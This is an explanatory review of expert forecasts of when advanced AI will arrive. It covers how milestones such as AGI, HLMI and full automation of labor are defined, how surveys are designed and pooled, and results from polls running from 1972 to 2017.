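# Expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and how many fall after 2030

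## What a forecast of AI's arrival states

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match or exceed people at most work. Researchers have collected them since 1972, first through small polls and later through large surveys, forecasting tournaments, prediction platforms and mathematical models. Since 2023, the heads and staff of AI companies have also given dates, mostly earlier ones. Published dates range from a year or two away to well into the next century.

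Some of that spread comes from people answering different questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, conclude that differing definitions explain part of the disagreement but leave a good deal unexplained, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different dates. To tell whether two forecasts conflict, a reader has to know what event each forecaster meant, how likely they thought it was to happen by the date they gave, and what they assumed.

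### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best-known milestone and the least exact. It broadly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but each source defines it differently. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forecasts "powerful AI" instead. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* traces that definition to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still fall well short of Amodei's.

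The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has mostly stopped using a general term for advanced AI and instead forecasts several narrower milestones. These milestones and two from academic surveys can be roughly ordered by how capable the AI must be to reach them.

The least demanding milestone here is the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a more exact definition for modelling. If the AI were deployed in the present day, it would have to keep a company's coding going as fast as human coders could without any AI, using at most 5% of the company's computing power.

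An automated coder can build whatever experiment a person requests, but a superhuman AI researcher must also be able to decide which experiments are worth the scarce computing time. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste, and requires the AI to match a research staff in which everyone is as good as the company's best researcher.

AGI in a strict sense comes next. The AI Futures Project's version is TED-AI (top-human-expert-dominating AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. Unlike an AI that only has to match the best AI researcher at research, it would also need to be able to argue a difficult tax appeal. Under a looser definition, AGI might come first, since an AI could well match the average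 office worker before one matches the best AI researcher at research.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) adds requirements for physical work and cost. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A system could qualify as TED-AI without being able to wire a new house, but HLMI would require a machine to do it better than an electrician and for less money.

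Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. No single task cleanly separates it from HLMI. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, accept that reaching HLMI seems to mean that FAOL has already arrived or is close. The closest thing to a dividing task is coordinating all the parts of a job. An electrician, for example, also notices that the plans are wrong and reorganises the day around it, which a respondent might count as part of the occupation without listing it as a task. Respondents have dated FAOL many decades later than HLMI. In both definitions, Grace and colleagues told them to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

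Small errors in wording can change what is being forecast. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name, HLMI, for a machine able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. That is a much easier standard to meet, and Grace and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that it should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless attach the Müller and Bostrom wording to results from the later surveys. They also describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey question expressly excluded. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has "better or more cheaply" where the survey had "and", so a machine that did every job badly but more cheaply than people would qualify.

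Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, so it does not fit on the ladder. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Later modellers have often quantified this, for example as a tenfold speed-up in economic growth. Transformative AI could come before HLMI if automated researchers transformed science while robots still had trouble with house wiring. It could also come long after HLMI if firms were slow to adopt capable machines. Sarma and colleagues note that factory productivity in the United States lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades, though they doubt that software will spread so slowly. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until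 2045 may therefore both be right.

### A forecast as a spread of probability

Once the event is defined, a full forecast gives a probability for every year, usually as the cumulative chance that the event has happened by each date. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster, Marta, has decided what counts as AGI and gives these figures in the autumn of 2026.

| By the end of | Marta's chance that AGI has arrived |
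|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2028 | 22% |
| 2029 | 32% |
| 2030 | 40% |
| 2031 | 46% |
| 2032 | 50% |
| 2040 | 70% |
| 2080 | 90% |
| 2100 | 92% |

Her median arrival year is 2032, meaning she thinks advanced AI is as likely as not to arrive by then. Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2028, to which she gives a 12% probability. Her 10% point is 2027 and her 90% point is 2080, and the probability beyond these dates forms the early and late tails of her forecast. The late tail is much longer because arrival cannot come before today but could be decades away. This skew is also why her mode is four years earlier than her median.

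Marta gives a 60% chance that AGI will arrive after 2030, so a journalist could truthfully write that she expects it after 2030, but not that she rules it out before then. She puts 32% on arrival before 2030 begins and 40% on arrival before it ends, so her probability of AGI "by 2030" differs by 8 points depending on whether the phrase includes that year.

A forecast's mode is easy to confuse with its median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers that compared the group's old mode with a newer median and reported the difference as a change of mind. (*AI 2027* was the group's scenario of rapid AI progress.) The forecasters had moved their dates later, but the comparison could not show by how much. The same comparison would make Marta's forecast appear to have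 moved four years later when it had not changed at all. The AI Futures Project concedes that it had not displayed its old medians prominently. It also publishes the date its model produces when every input is set to its median value, which looks like a median forecast but can differ noticeably from the median of many simulated futures.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI forecasting, describes errors in how people make and read forecasts in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a conversation with the interviewer Rob Wiblin. Two of these errors are that readers take in a single date and ignore the error bars, and that forecasters use the same words for very different things.

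### Conditional forecasts

Many forecasts are conditional. Grace and colleagues asked for HLMI dates on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but did not attach this assumption to FAOL. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The group admitted that it had been unclear about this, since its documentation implied an allowance for such slowdowns while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. It now deliberately excludes slowdowns because it considers that forecast more informative than a guess at how much slowing to expect.

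An unconditional forecast also includes the cases where a conditional forecast's assumption fails. Suppose Marta gives a 40% chance of advanced AI by 2030, assuming no deliberate slowdown. She thinks a slowdown is 25% likely, and would give a 12% chance by 2030 if it happened. Her unconditional chance is then 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 12%, or 33%.

"Assuming it arrives before 2100" is a different sort of condition. It always makes dates earlier because it excludes futures in which AGI comes later or never. Marta gives a 92% chance of AGI by 2100. To apply the condition, she divides her other figures by 0.92, so her 46% for 2031 becomes 50% and her median moves one year earlier. The condition matters much more for a sceptic who gives AGI a 40% chance this century. Their conditional median is the year by which they see a 20% chance of AGI, and they have no unconditional median before 2100.

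### Asking for a forecast, and combining the answers

Survey respondents don't give a probability for every year, so researchers ask for a few points and fill in the rest of the curve. They can ask by what year there is a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of advanced AI, or they can ask for the chance that it arrives within 10, 20 or 50 years. In theory the two methods are equivalent, since both sample points from the same curve, but people tend to give later forecasts when the years are fixed. Grace and colleagues have found this effect repeatedly and do not know which version is more accurate, so they ask half of their respondents each version and weight the two equally.

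Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to them. This smooth curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually fits the three points only approximately. It also has to reach 100% eventually, so it can't represent a respondent's view that HLMI may never come.

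That leaves the problem of turning many curves into one date. A simple method is to take each person's median and report the middle one. Grace and colleagues instead pool the curves, averaging everyone's probability at each date:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is the probability person $i$ gives to AI arriving by time $t$, and $n$ is the number of people. The pooled median is the date at which this average reaches 50%. It can be far from the middle respondent's date, as three more invented forecasters show.

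| | Own median | Chance by 2027 | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2029 | 30% | 80% | 88% |
| Forecaster B | 2035 | 3% | 50% | 62% |
| Forecaster C | 2075 | 0% | 5% | 9% |
| Pooled curve | between 2035 and 2040 | 11% | 45% | 53% |

The median of the three medians is 2035, and it would stay there even if C's median moved to 2300, because only the middle value counts. The pooled median is a few years later because C's low probabilities lower the average. The pooled forecast also gives an 11% chance of arrival by 2027, although B thinks that very unlikely and C thinks it impossible. Nearly all of the 11% comes from A. So a pooled 10% point may reflect the views of a minority who expect AI early more than the typical respondent's own uncertainty.

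Survey researchers often draw a band around a pooled curve to show how precisely they have measured the average opinion. Grace and colleagues warn that a narrower band doesn't necessarily mean growing agreement, because the band also narrows when more people answer.

### The people who make forecasts

Researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences know the technology firsthand, and there are enough of them to show the range of opinion in the field. But Grace and colleagues say that their own respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it, and people who chose the field may be too optimistic about its prospects. 80,000 Hours adds that publishing on one type of algorithm does not make someone good at judging broad trends across AI.

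AI company leaders and their staff see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also have money to raise and products to sell, and people who expect little from AI seldom go to work there. The AI Futures Project sensibly argues that their forecasts still deserve some weight. If nobody at these companies thought an automated coder was possible by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to think it wouldn't happen, so the fact that some do think it possible must be a little evidence that it will.

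Superforecasters have forecast accurately in past tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a few years. They tend to know less about AI than AI experts do, and nobody yet knows whether their skill carries over to an unprecedented event that may be decades away.

Specialist forecasters, such as the AI Futures Project, spend much of their time estimating when advanced AI will arrive, and they publish the reasoning behind their dates. They are probably subject to selection bias, since few people would spend years forecasting advanced AI unless they already thought it was important and possibly near. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus probably have a similar bias, because the platform seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

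These groups overlap. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project used to work at OpenAI, and his colleague Eli Lifland also helps lead Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters. When a company insider, a superforecaster and a specialist agree on a date, they may not have reached it independently.

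## Polls of researchers from 1972 to 2013

Researchers ran about ten polls on human-level AI between 1972 and 2013. Most were small, and several reached only people who had chosen to attend a conference on the subject.

### Michie's poll of 1972

The oldest known poll comes from Donald Michie, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported estimates from 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take to produce a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie saw no objective basis for predicting progress, so he offered the answers only as a sample of opinion. He wrote so little about the method that it isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself, as AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out. (AI Impacts is a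 research group that catalogues AI forecasts and runs surveys of its own.)

Respondents apparently had five answers to choose from.

| Years until human-level AI | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 17 | 27% |
| 50 | 19 | 31% |
| More than 50 | 25 | 40% |

These counts come from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which took them from Michie's graph. The paper gives them as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are almost certainly head-counts, with a few of the 67 people polled skipping the question. If so, 71% of those who answered chose 50 years or more.

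The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. This figure is rough, because anyone who expected human-level AI in 35 years had to pick either 20 or 50. Even so, Grace (2015) uses the poll in *Michie and overoptimism* to challenge the common belief that early AI researchers were absurdly optimistic. Almost every later poll had a shorter median, usually 30 to 40 years. The belief may rest on public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than survey answers and are scarce for this period. The collection Grace checked has only eleven other predictions from before 1980.

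When Grace wrote, almost three quarters of the respondents had named a date that was still in the future. The 50-year date passed in 2022, so only the 40% who chose "more than 50" could still be right. Only they could have meant a date after 2030, 58 years after the poll, but the poll doesn't show how many did.

### Conference polls from 2006 to 2011

The next polls came more than 30 years later, and their results varied widely by audience. In 2006, 123 people at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, voted on the earliest date at which machines could "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". According to the results Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers, 41% chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose never. Only 7% expected it within 25 years, so 93% put it after 2031 or ruled it out. The wording was very demanding, because a machine that could do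 every job might still fail to simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

People at a conference devoted to AGI gave much earlier dates. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 participants in AGI-09, held in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students, and most of the rest worked at research organisations or companies. All but four said they were doing AI research.

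The participants gave dates for four milestones: passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to be taken for a human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing humans. For the Turing test, AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The median dates for a 50% chance of the third-grade and Nobel-quality milestones were 2030 and 2045, respectively.

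It's unclear how much ability the 2040 date implies. Some participants asked what counted as a Turing test, and the researchers encouraged them to imagine an hour of conversation, since a chatbot might get through five minutes by trickery. Participants also disagreed about which milestones were harder. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its superior abilities to pass as a person (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*). When asked to imagine $100 billion of extra funding, participants changed their dates by only a few years. Several thought so much money would slow the field down, partly by turning researchers into administrators.

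Two other polls surveyed similar groups. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 replies at a conference on the future of machine intelligence and found median dates of 2028, 2050 and 2150 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. They acknowledged in their announcement that a small study of a self-selected group proved nothing in particular. In 2011 and 2012, Alexander Kruel put a similar question to 37 people, around half of whom worked on AGI. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists his medians as 2025, 2035 and 2070. Kruel asked only about AI that matched people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which may partly explain why his medians are earlier.

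### Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–2013

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a broader sample. They sent the same questionnaire to four groups:

- **Philosophy and Theory of AI (PT-AI)**: participants in a 2011 conference that Müller had organised. Most did theoretical rather than technical work, and many doubted claims of easy progress.
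- **AGI**: participants in two conferences on AGI and its effects, held in Oxford in December 2012. Most did technical work and thought the field should return to the goal of general intelligence.
- **EETN**: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published AI researchers.
- **TOP100**: the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine. They were older than the average academic, and many were based in the United States.

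The questionnaire used the looser meaning of HLMI, a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". Müller and Bostrom chose a new term because they feared that "artificial general intelligence" or "singularity" would associate the survey with a particular camp. They later regretted leaving "most" vague. It could mean most of the job titles in a directory or the jobs that most working people do, and a machine might be able to do one set of jobs long before the other.

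Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption. For each of the three probabilities, they picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never".

| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
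| TOP100 | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The years are medians of the individual answers, not points on a pooled curve. Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their replies once in each, so fewer than 170 people may have taken part.

Müller and Bostrom summarise the result as a 50% chance "around 2040-2050" and a 90% chance by 2075. The median reply for the 50% date was 2040, and the range reflects differences between the groups. The mean was 2081 because a few people gave dates centuries away.

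Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their averages. Only seven respondents ticked "never" for a 50% chance, so including them would hardly change the median, but 28 ticked it for a 90% chance. If the other 142 all gave a year, 2075 is the median of those 142 answers. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, which would be later than 2075 unless many people chose 2075 itself.

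### How the mix of respondents changes the median

AGI conference participants were 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied. Of the groups polled, they also gave the earliest 50% date. Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised the AGI conferences and announced the poll there, which probably raised this group's response rate. Most of the Greek researchers and highly cited authors would not have known who Müller and Bostrom were.

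The combined median of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's, although the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. This could happen if, to use invented percentages, 60% of the AGI group and 43% of everyone else named 2040 or earlier for a 50% chance, with many in the AGI group choosing 2040 exactly.

| Sample | AGI group's share | Share naming 2040 or earlier |
|---|---|---|
| The actual replies | 42% | 50% |
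| Every group replies at the same rate | 20% | 46% |
| AGI participants are 1 in 50 of all AI researchers | 2% | 43% |

Each person's forecast is the same in every row, but the median is later than 2040 in the second and third. The median could also jump several years at once, because people tend to choose round years. If few of them named 2041 to 2044, it could move to 2045 or 2050. A few extreme answers have little effect on a median, but surveying too many people of one kind can still skew it.

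Equal response rates would correct only part of the problem, because Müller and Bostrom also chose whom to invite. They invited more AGI conference participants than highly cited authors, though the participants surely made up much less than a fifth of the field.

The difference between these two groups is less certain than the medians suggest. The highly cited group had only 29 replies, and its mean date for a 50% chance was 2072, compared with 2073 for the AGI group. The medians are probably the better guide, because a few very late answers can shift a mean by decades, but the survey alone can't establish a reliable ten-year gap.

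AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares predictions made after 2000, mostly in public statements. The median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside the field. In Toby Walsh's 2017 survey, however, non-experts gave earlier dates than AI researchers.

Selection could produce such a gap even if nobody were biased. Suppose a thousand students guess when human-level AI will arrive, and their guesses are imprecise but right on average. Those who happen to guess early are more likely to think AGI is worth working on. A poll at an AGI conference ten years later would reach mainly them, and its median would be too early. People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers were working on the problem most directly, so they may have known something other researchers didn't, and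 the polls can't distinguish that from selection.

Sceptics who refuse to answer can also skew a poll's sample. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote at the PT-AI conference, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To check whether others had stayed away for the same reason, Müller and Bostrom randomly chose 28 people who hadn't replied, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by email. Three replied. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents favoured later dates, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence. The check also missed the people most likely to share Dreyfus's view, since 25 of the 28 still didn't reply.

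### What the polls left for after 2030

In every poll that asked for probabilities, the median date by which respondents gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving was before 2030, and the median date for a 50% chance was after 2030. The typical respondent therefore thought there was a 50% to 90% chance that it would arrive after 2030 or never.

Assuming that the probability rises evenly between the two dates gives a rough estimate within that range. For all of Müller and Bostrom's replies combined, the probability rises from 10% in 2022 to 50% in 2040. The chance of arrival by 2030, 8 years into that 18-year period, is then 10% + (8/18 × 40%), or about 28%, which leaves about 72% for later.

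| Poll | 10% date | 50% date | Estimated chance after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 (Turing test) | 2020 | 2040 | 70% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2028 | 2050 | 86% |
| Kruel | 2025 | 2035 | 70% |
| Müller and Bostrom: PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 79% |
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 72% |
| Müller and Bostrom: EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 77% |
| Müller and Bostrom: TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 81% |
| Müller and Bostrom: all | 2022 | 2040 | 72% |

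Even the AGI enthusiasts thought arrival after 2030 was more than twice as likely as arrival before then. The highly cited authors differed from them by only about 9 percentage points on this question, although their median date was ten years later.

By October 2026 all of the 10% dates had passed except Sandberg and Bostrom's 2028, and the earliest 50% date, Kruel's 2035, was still to come. If human-level AI hasn't arrived, the missed 10% dates are only weak evidence that the respondents were wrong, because they gave a 90% chance that it wouldn't have arrived by then. The seven missed dates also aren't separate tests, because the polls were about much the same event and some people may have answered more than one.

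On the same straight-line estimate, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI a 19% chance of arriving by 2026 and a further 9% chance of arriving between then and 2030. If HLMI hasn't arrived by 2026, their forecast implies an 11% chance that it will arrive by 2030 (9% divided by the remaining 81%) and an 89% chance that it will arrive later or never. This calculation leaves out anything AI researchers have learned since 2013.

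## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2019

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers moved from polling small conference audiences to surveying hundreds of people who publish on AI. The new samples were much less dominated by AGI enthusiasts and were large enough to show how much the answers depended on the wording of the questions.

### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. The survey was the first in a series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI).

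To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, the survey team left the topic out of the invitation, kept the survey to about 12 minutes and paid people for completing it. The team also compared respondents with about 400 randomly chosen authors who hadn't replied. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for those who hadn't replied, and had fewer citations. These differences probably didn't affect the forecast dates much, because neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

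The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). For FAOL, it gave a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years (by 2138). If the probability of HLMI rises evenly between its two dates, it reaches about 16% by 2030, leaving about an 84% chance that HLMI arrives later or never. The equivalent chance for FAOL is more than 90%.

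The typical respondent thought early arrival less likely than the combined forecast suggests. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the median date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 15 or 20 years away, depending on how the question was asked, and both dates fall after 2030. The combined forecast reaches 10% earlier because a minority of respondents thought HLMI might be very close.

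### Fitting a curve to three answers

The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's three answers has this formula:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

$F(t)$ is the chance that HLMI arrives within $t$ years. The two adjustable numbers are the shape, $k$, and the scale, $\theta$. $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. A computer then finds the values of $k$ and $\theta$ that bring the curve closest to the three answers, by minimising the sum of the squared errors:

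$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(F(t_j)-p_j\bigr)^2$$

Each $p_j$ is the probability that the respondent gave, or was asked about, for a date $t_j$ years away.

Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100, which are the median answers of the people who were asked to name years. When $k=2$, the formula simplifies to $F(t)=1-(1+t/\theta)e^{-t/\theta}$. With $\theta=24.5$ years, it gives 13%, 49% and 91% at the three dates, close to the respondent's answers. The combined forecast pools the individual respondents' curves.

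### Asking for years or for probabilities

Half of the respondents named years for HLMI, and the other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. (The 40 was a typo for 50 in the questionnaire.) The curve from the example above makes the two groups comparable.

| Years from 2016 | Chance implied by the median answers of people who named years | Median answer of people who gave probabilities |
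|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 1% |
| 20 | 20% | 10% |
| 40 | 49% | 30% |

The effect can be even larger for a single job. People who named years thought there was a 90% chance that machines could replace surgeons within 50 years, while those who gave probabilities put it at only 50%.

Naming years shortened the forecast wait for HLMI by about 29% in 2016, after allowing for differences in region, seniority, citations and gender. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in a similar survey from 2019. They describe it as 57%, but they seem to have read a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. Since $e^{-0.57}$ is about 0.57, the forecast wait was 57% as long, or 43% shorter. They ask anyone citing the result to mention that it would not be statistically significant after a correction for the number of factors they tested.

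Müller and Bostrom had asked people to name years, so the closest match in the 2016 survey is the half of respondents who did the same. Their median was 40 years, which Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reports as 2057, compared with 2035 to 2050 in earlier surveys. She found the later date surprising after several years of rapid progress in machine learning, but less so because her team had made the definition of HLMI stricter.

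### Where respondents had studied

Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The figures for China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, were 28 and 76 years. Forecasts for most of the specific jobs differed much less.

| 50% chance, in years from 2016 | Asia | Europe | North America |
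|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| FAOL | 104 | 131 | 169 |

Nobody has a good explanation for the regional difference. It may have more to do with where people come from than where they work, since many respondents who had studied in Asia had since moved elsewhere. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, compared people by where they lived instead and found that, if anything, residents of Asia gave slightly later dates than residents of North America, though their sample was smaller. Zhang's team again found earlier dates among people who had studied in Asia, but this result has the same statistical caveat as their wording effect.

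Researchers also seem not to have realized how much they disagreed. Grace reports that more than half thought their HLMI forecast differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's.

### Why FAOL came so much later than HLMI

The team meant the HLMI and FAOL questions as two ways of asking about human-level AI, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single wording. The combined forecasts put FAOL 77 years after HLMI, although Grace argues that FAOL should if anything come first, because jobs are presumably only some of the tasks people do.

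Different people answered the two questions, so this result doesn't require any respondent to have contradicted themselves. But respondents were assigned at random, so the FAOL group is unlikely to have been more sceptical by chance.

The curve-fitting may have exaggerated the gap. The FAOL respondents who gave probabilities were asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, and their median answer for 50 years was 3%. The date at which their fitted curves reach 50% therefore depends heavily on the shape of the gamma distribution well beyond 50 years. The gap is still 50 years among respondents who named years themselves, so curve-fitting can't fully explain it.

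AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows how the two questions differed.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Feasibility or adoption | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same instruction, given before the list of jobs |
| Disruption to science | Assume no major negative disruption | No assumption stated |
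| Earlier questions about automation | None | Four specific jobs, then a job likely to be among the last automated |

The answers about specific jobs are the best evidence on what caused the gap.

| Median answers | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 years | 13.5 years | 20 years | 60% |
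| Surgeon | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | 20% |
| **HLMI** | 15 years | 40 years | 100 years | 10% |
| AI researcher | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years | 1% |
| **FAOL** | 50 years | 90 years | 200 years | 0.01% |
| A job likely to be among the last | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 0% |

People may imagine something harder when they think about a whole job than about individual tasks. The strongest evidence for this is that respondents put the automation of AI researchers ten years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though a machine that can do every task can do AI research. They were asked about AI researchers before full automation of labor (FAOL), so the need to automate all jobs can't explain the difference.

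A comparison with mathematics supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Some respondents were asked when AI would routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals, including choosing what to prove. Those who gave probabilities put the chance of this within 20 years at 20%, compared with 1% for automating AI researchers. But among those who named years, the median date for a 50% chance was 50 years away in both cases.

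The questionnaire doesn't support a sharp distinction between tasks and occupations. Its definition of FAOL treats a whole occupation as a task by requiring that, for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task".

Respondents may have been thinking about when employers would actually replace people, as Sarma and colleagues assume, rather than when AI could do the work. The instructions ruled this out twice, though respondents may not have followed them. But respondents gave a 50% chance that truck drivers' work could be automated within 10 years, which would be very fast for replacing the world's trucks. Slow adoption also doesn't explain the late date for AI researchers, whose employers would presumably be among the quickest to use AI.

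Unlike the HLMI question, the FAOL question didn't assume that science would continue without disruption, so respondents could have allowed for a war or some other catastrophe. This can't explain much of the gap. Suppose HLMI and FAOL are the same event, with a 10% chance within 20 years if science continues. To reduce that to the median FAOL answer of 0.01%, respondents would have to think a disruption was 99.9% likely.

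People who answered the FAOL question had already considered four jobs and then named one they expected to be among the last automated. Having put that job a century away, they could hardly say that all jobs would be automatable in 40 years. Their FAOL answers are almost the same as their answers for the late job. The median FAOL date is ten years earlier, which makes little sense if FAOL includes that job but is easy to understand if people used their previous answer as a rough guide. HLMI respondents were not prompted to think about the hardest case first.

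The earlier questions are probably the main reason that forecasts for FAOL were so late, but the date given for automating the job of AI researcher suggests that asking about jobs had some separate effect. A better test would be to ask one random group about FAOL without first asking about other jobs, and another about HLMI after asking about those jobs. The 2016 survey included neither group. AI Impacts (2022) kept the FAOL wording in its next questionnaire, so the large gap that remained in later surveys doesn't show which explanation is right.

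How optimistic researchers appear depends heavily on which of the two results is used. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the HLMI dates have been reported far more widely than the FAOL dates, and combines the two into one estimate. This seems reasonable if both questions were meant to measure the same thing, although averaging the answers doesn't remove whatever bias made them differ. According to 80,000 Hours, Katja Grace herself considers researchers' guesses only weak evidence about when AI will arrive.

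### Experts and non-experts in 2017

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that including AGI researchers had made Müller and Bostrom's dates too early. He asked the same question, with their looser definition of HLMI (most jobs rather than every task). He surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of the news website *The Conversation*.

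| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Estimated chance after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | more than 90% |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | more than 90% |
| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | 78% |

These dates are approximate because respondents chose from a short list that jumped from 2050 to 2075 and then to 2100. The experts' 90% dates are especially rough, since the only options beyond 2100 were "after 2100" and "never".

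The AI experts' median was 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's. Both surveys used the same definition, so that can't explain the difference, but the smaller share of AGI researchers probably explains much of it. The non-experts' median was almost identical to Müller and Bostrom's, but they may not have been typical of the public, since most were graduates and they had found the survey through an article about a computer beating top poker players.

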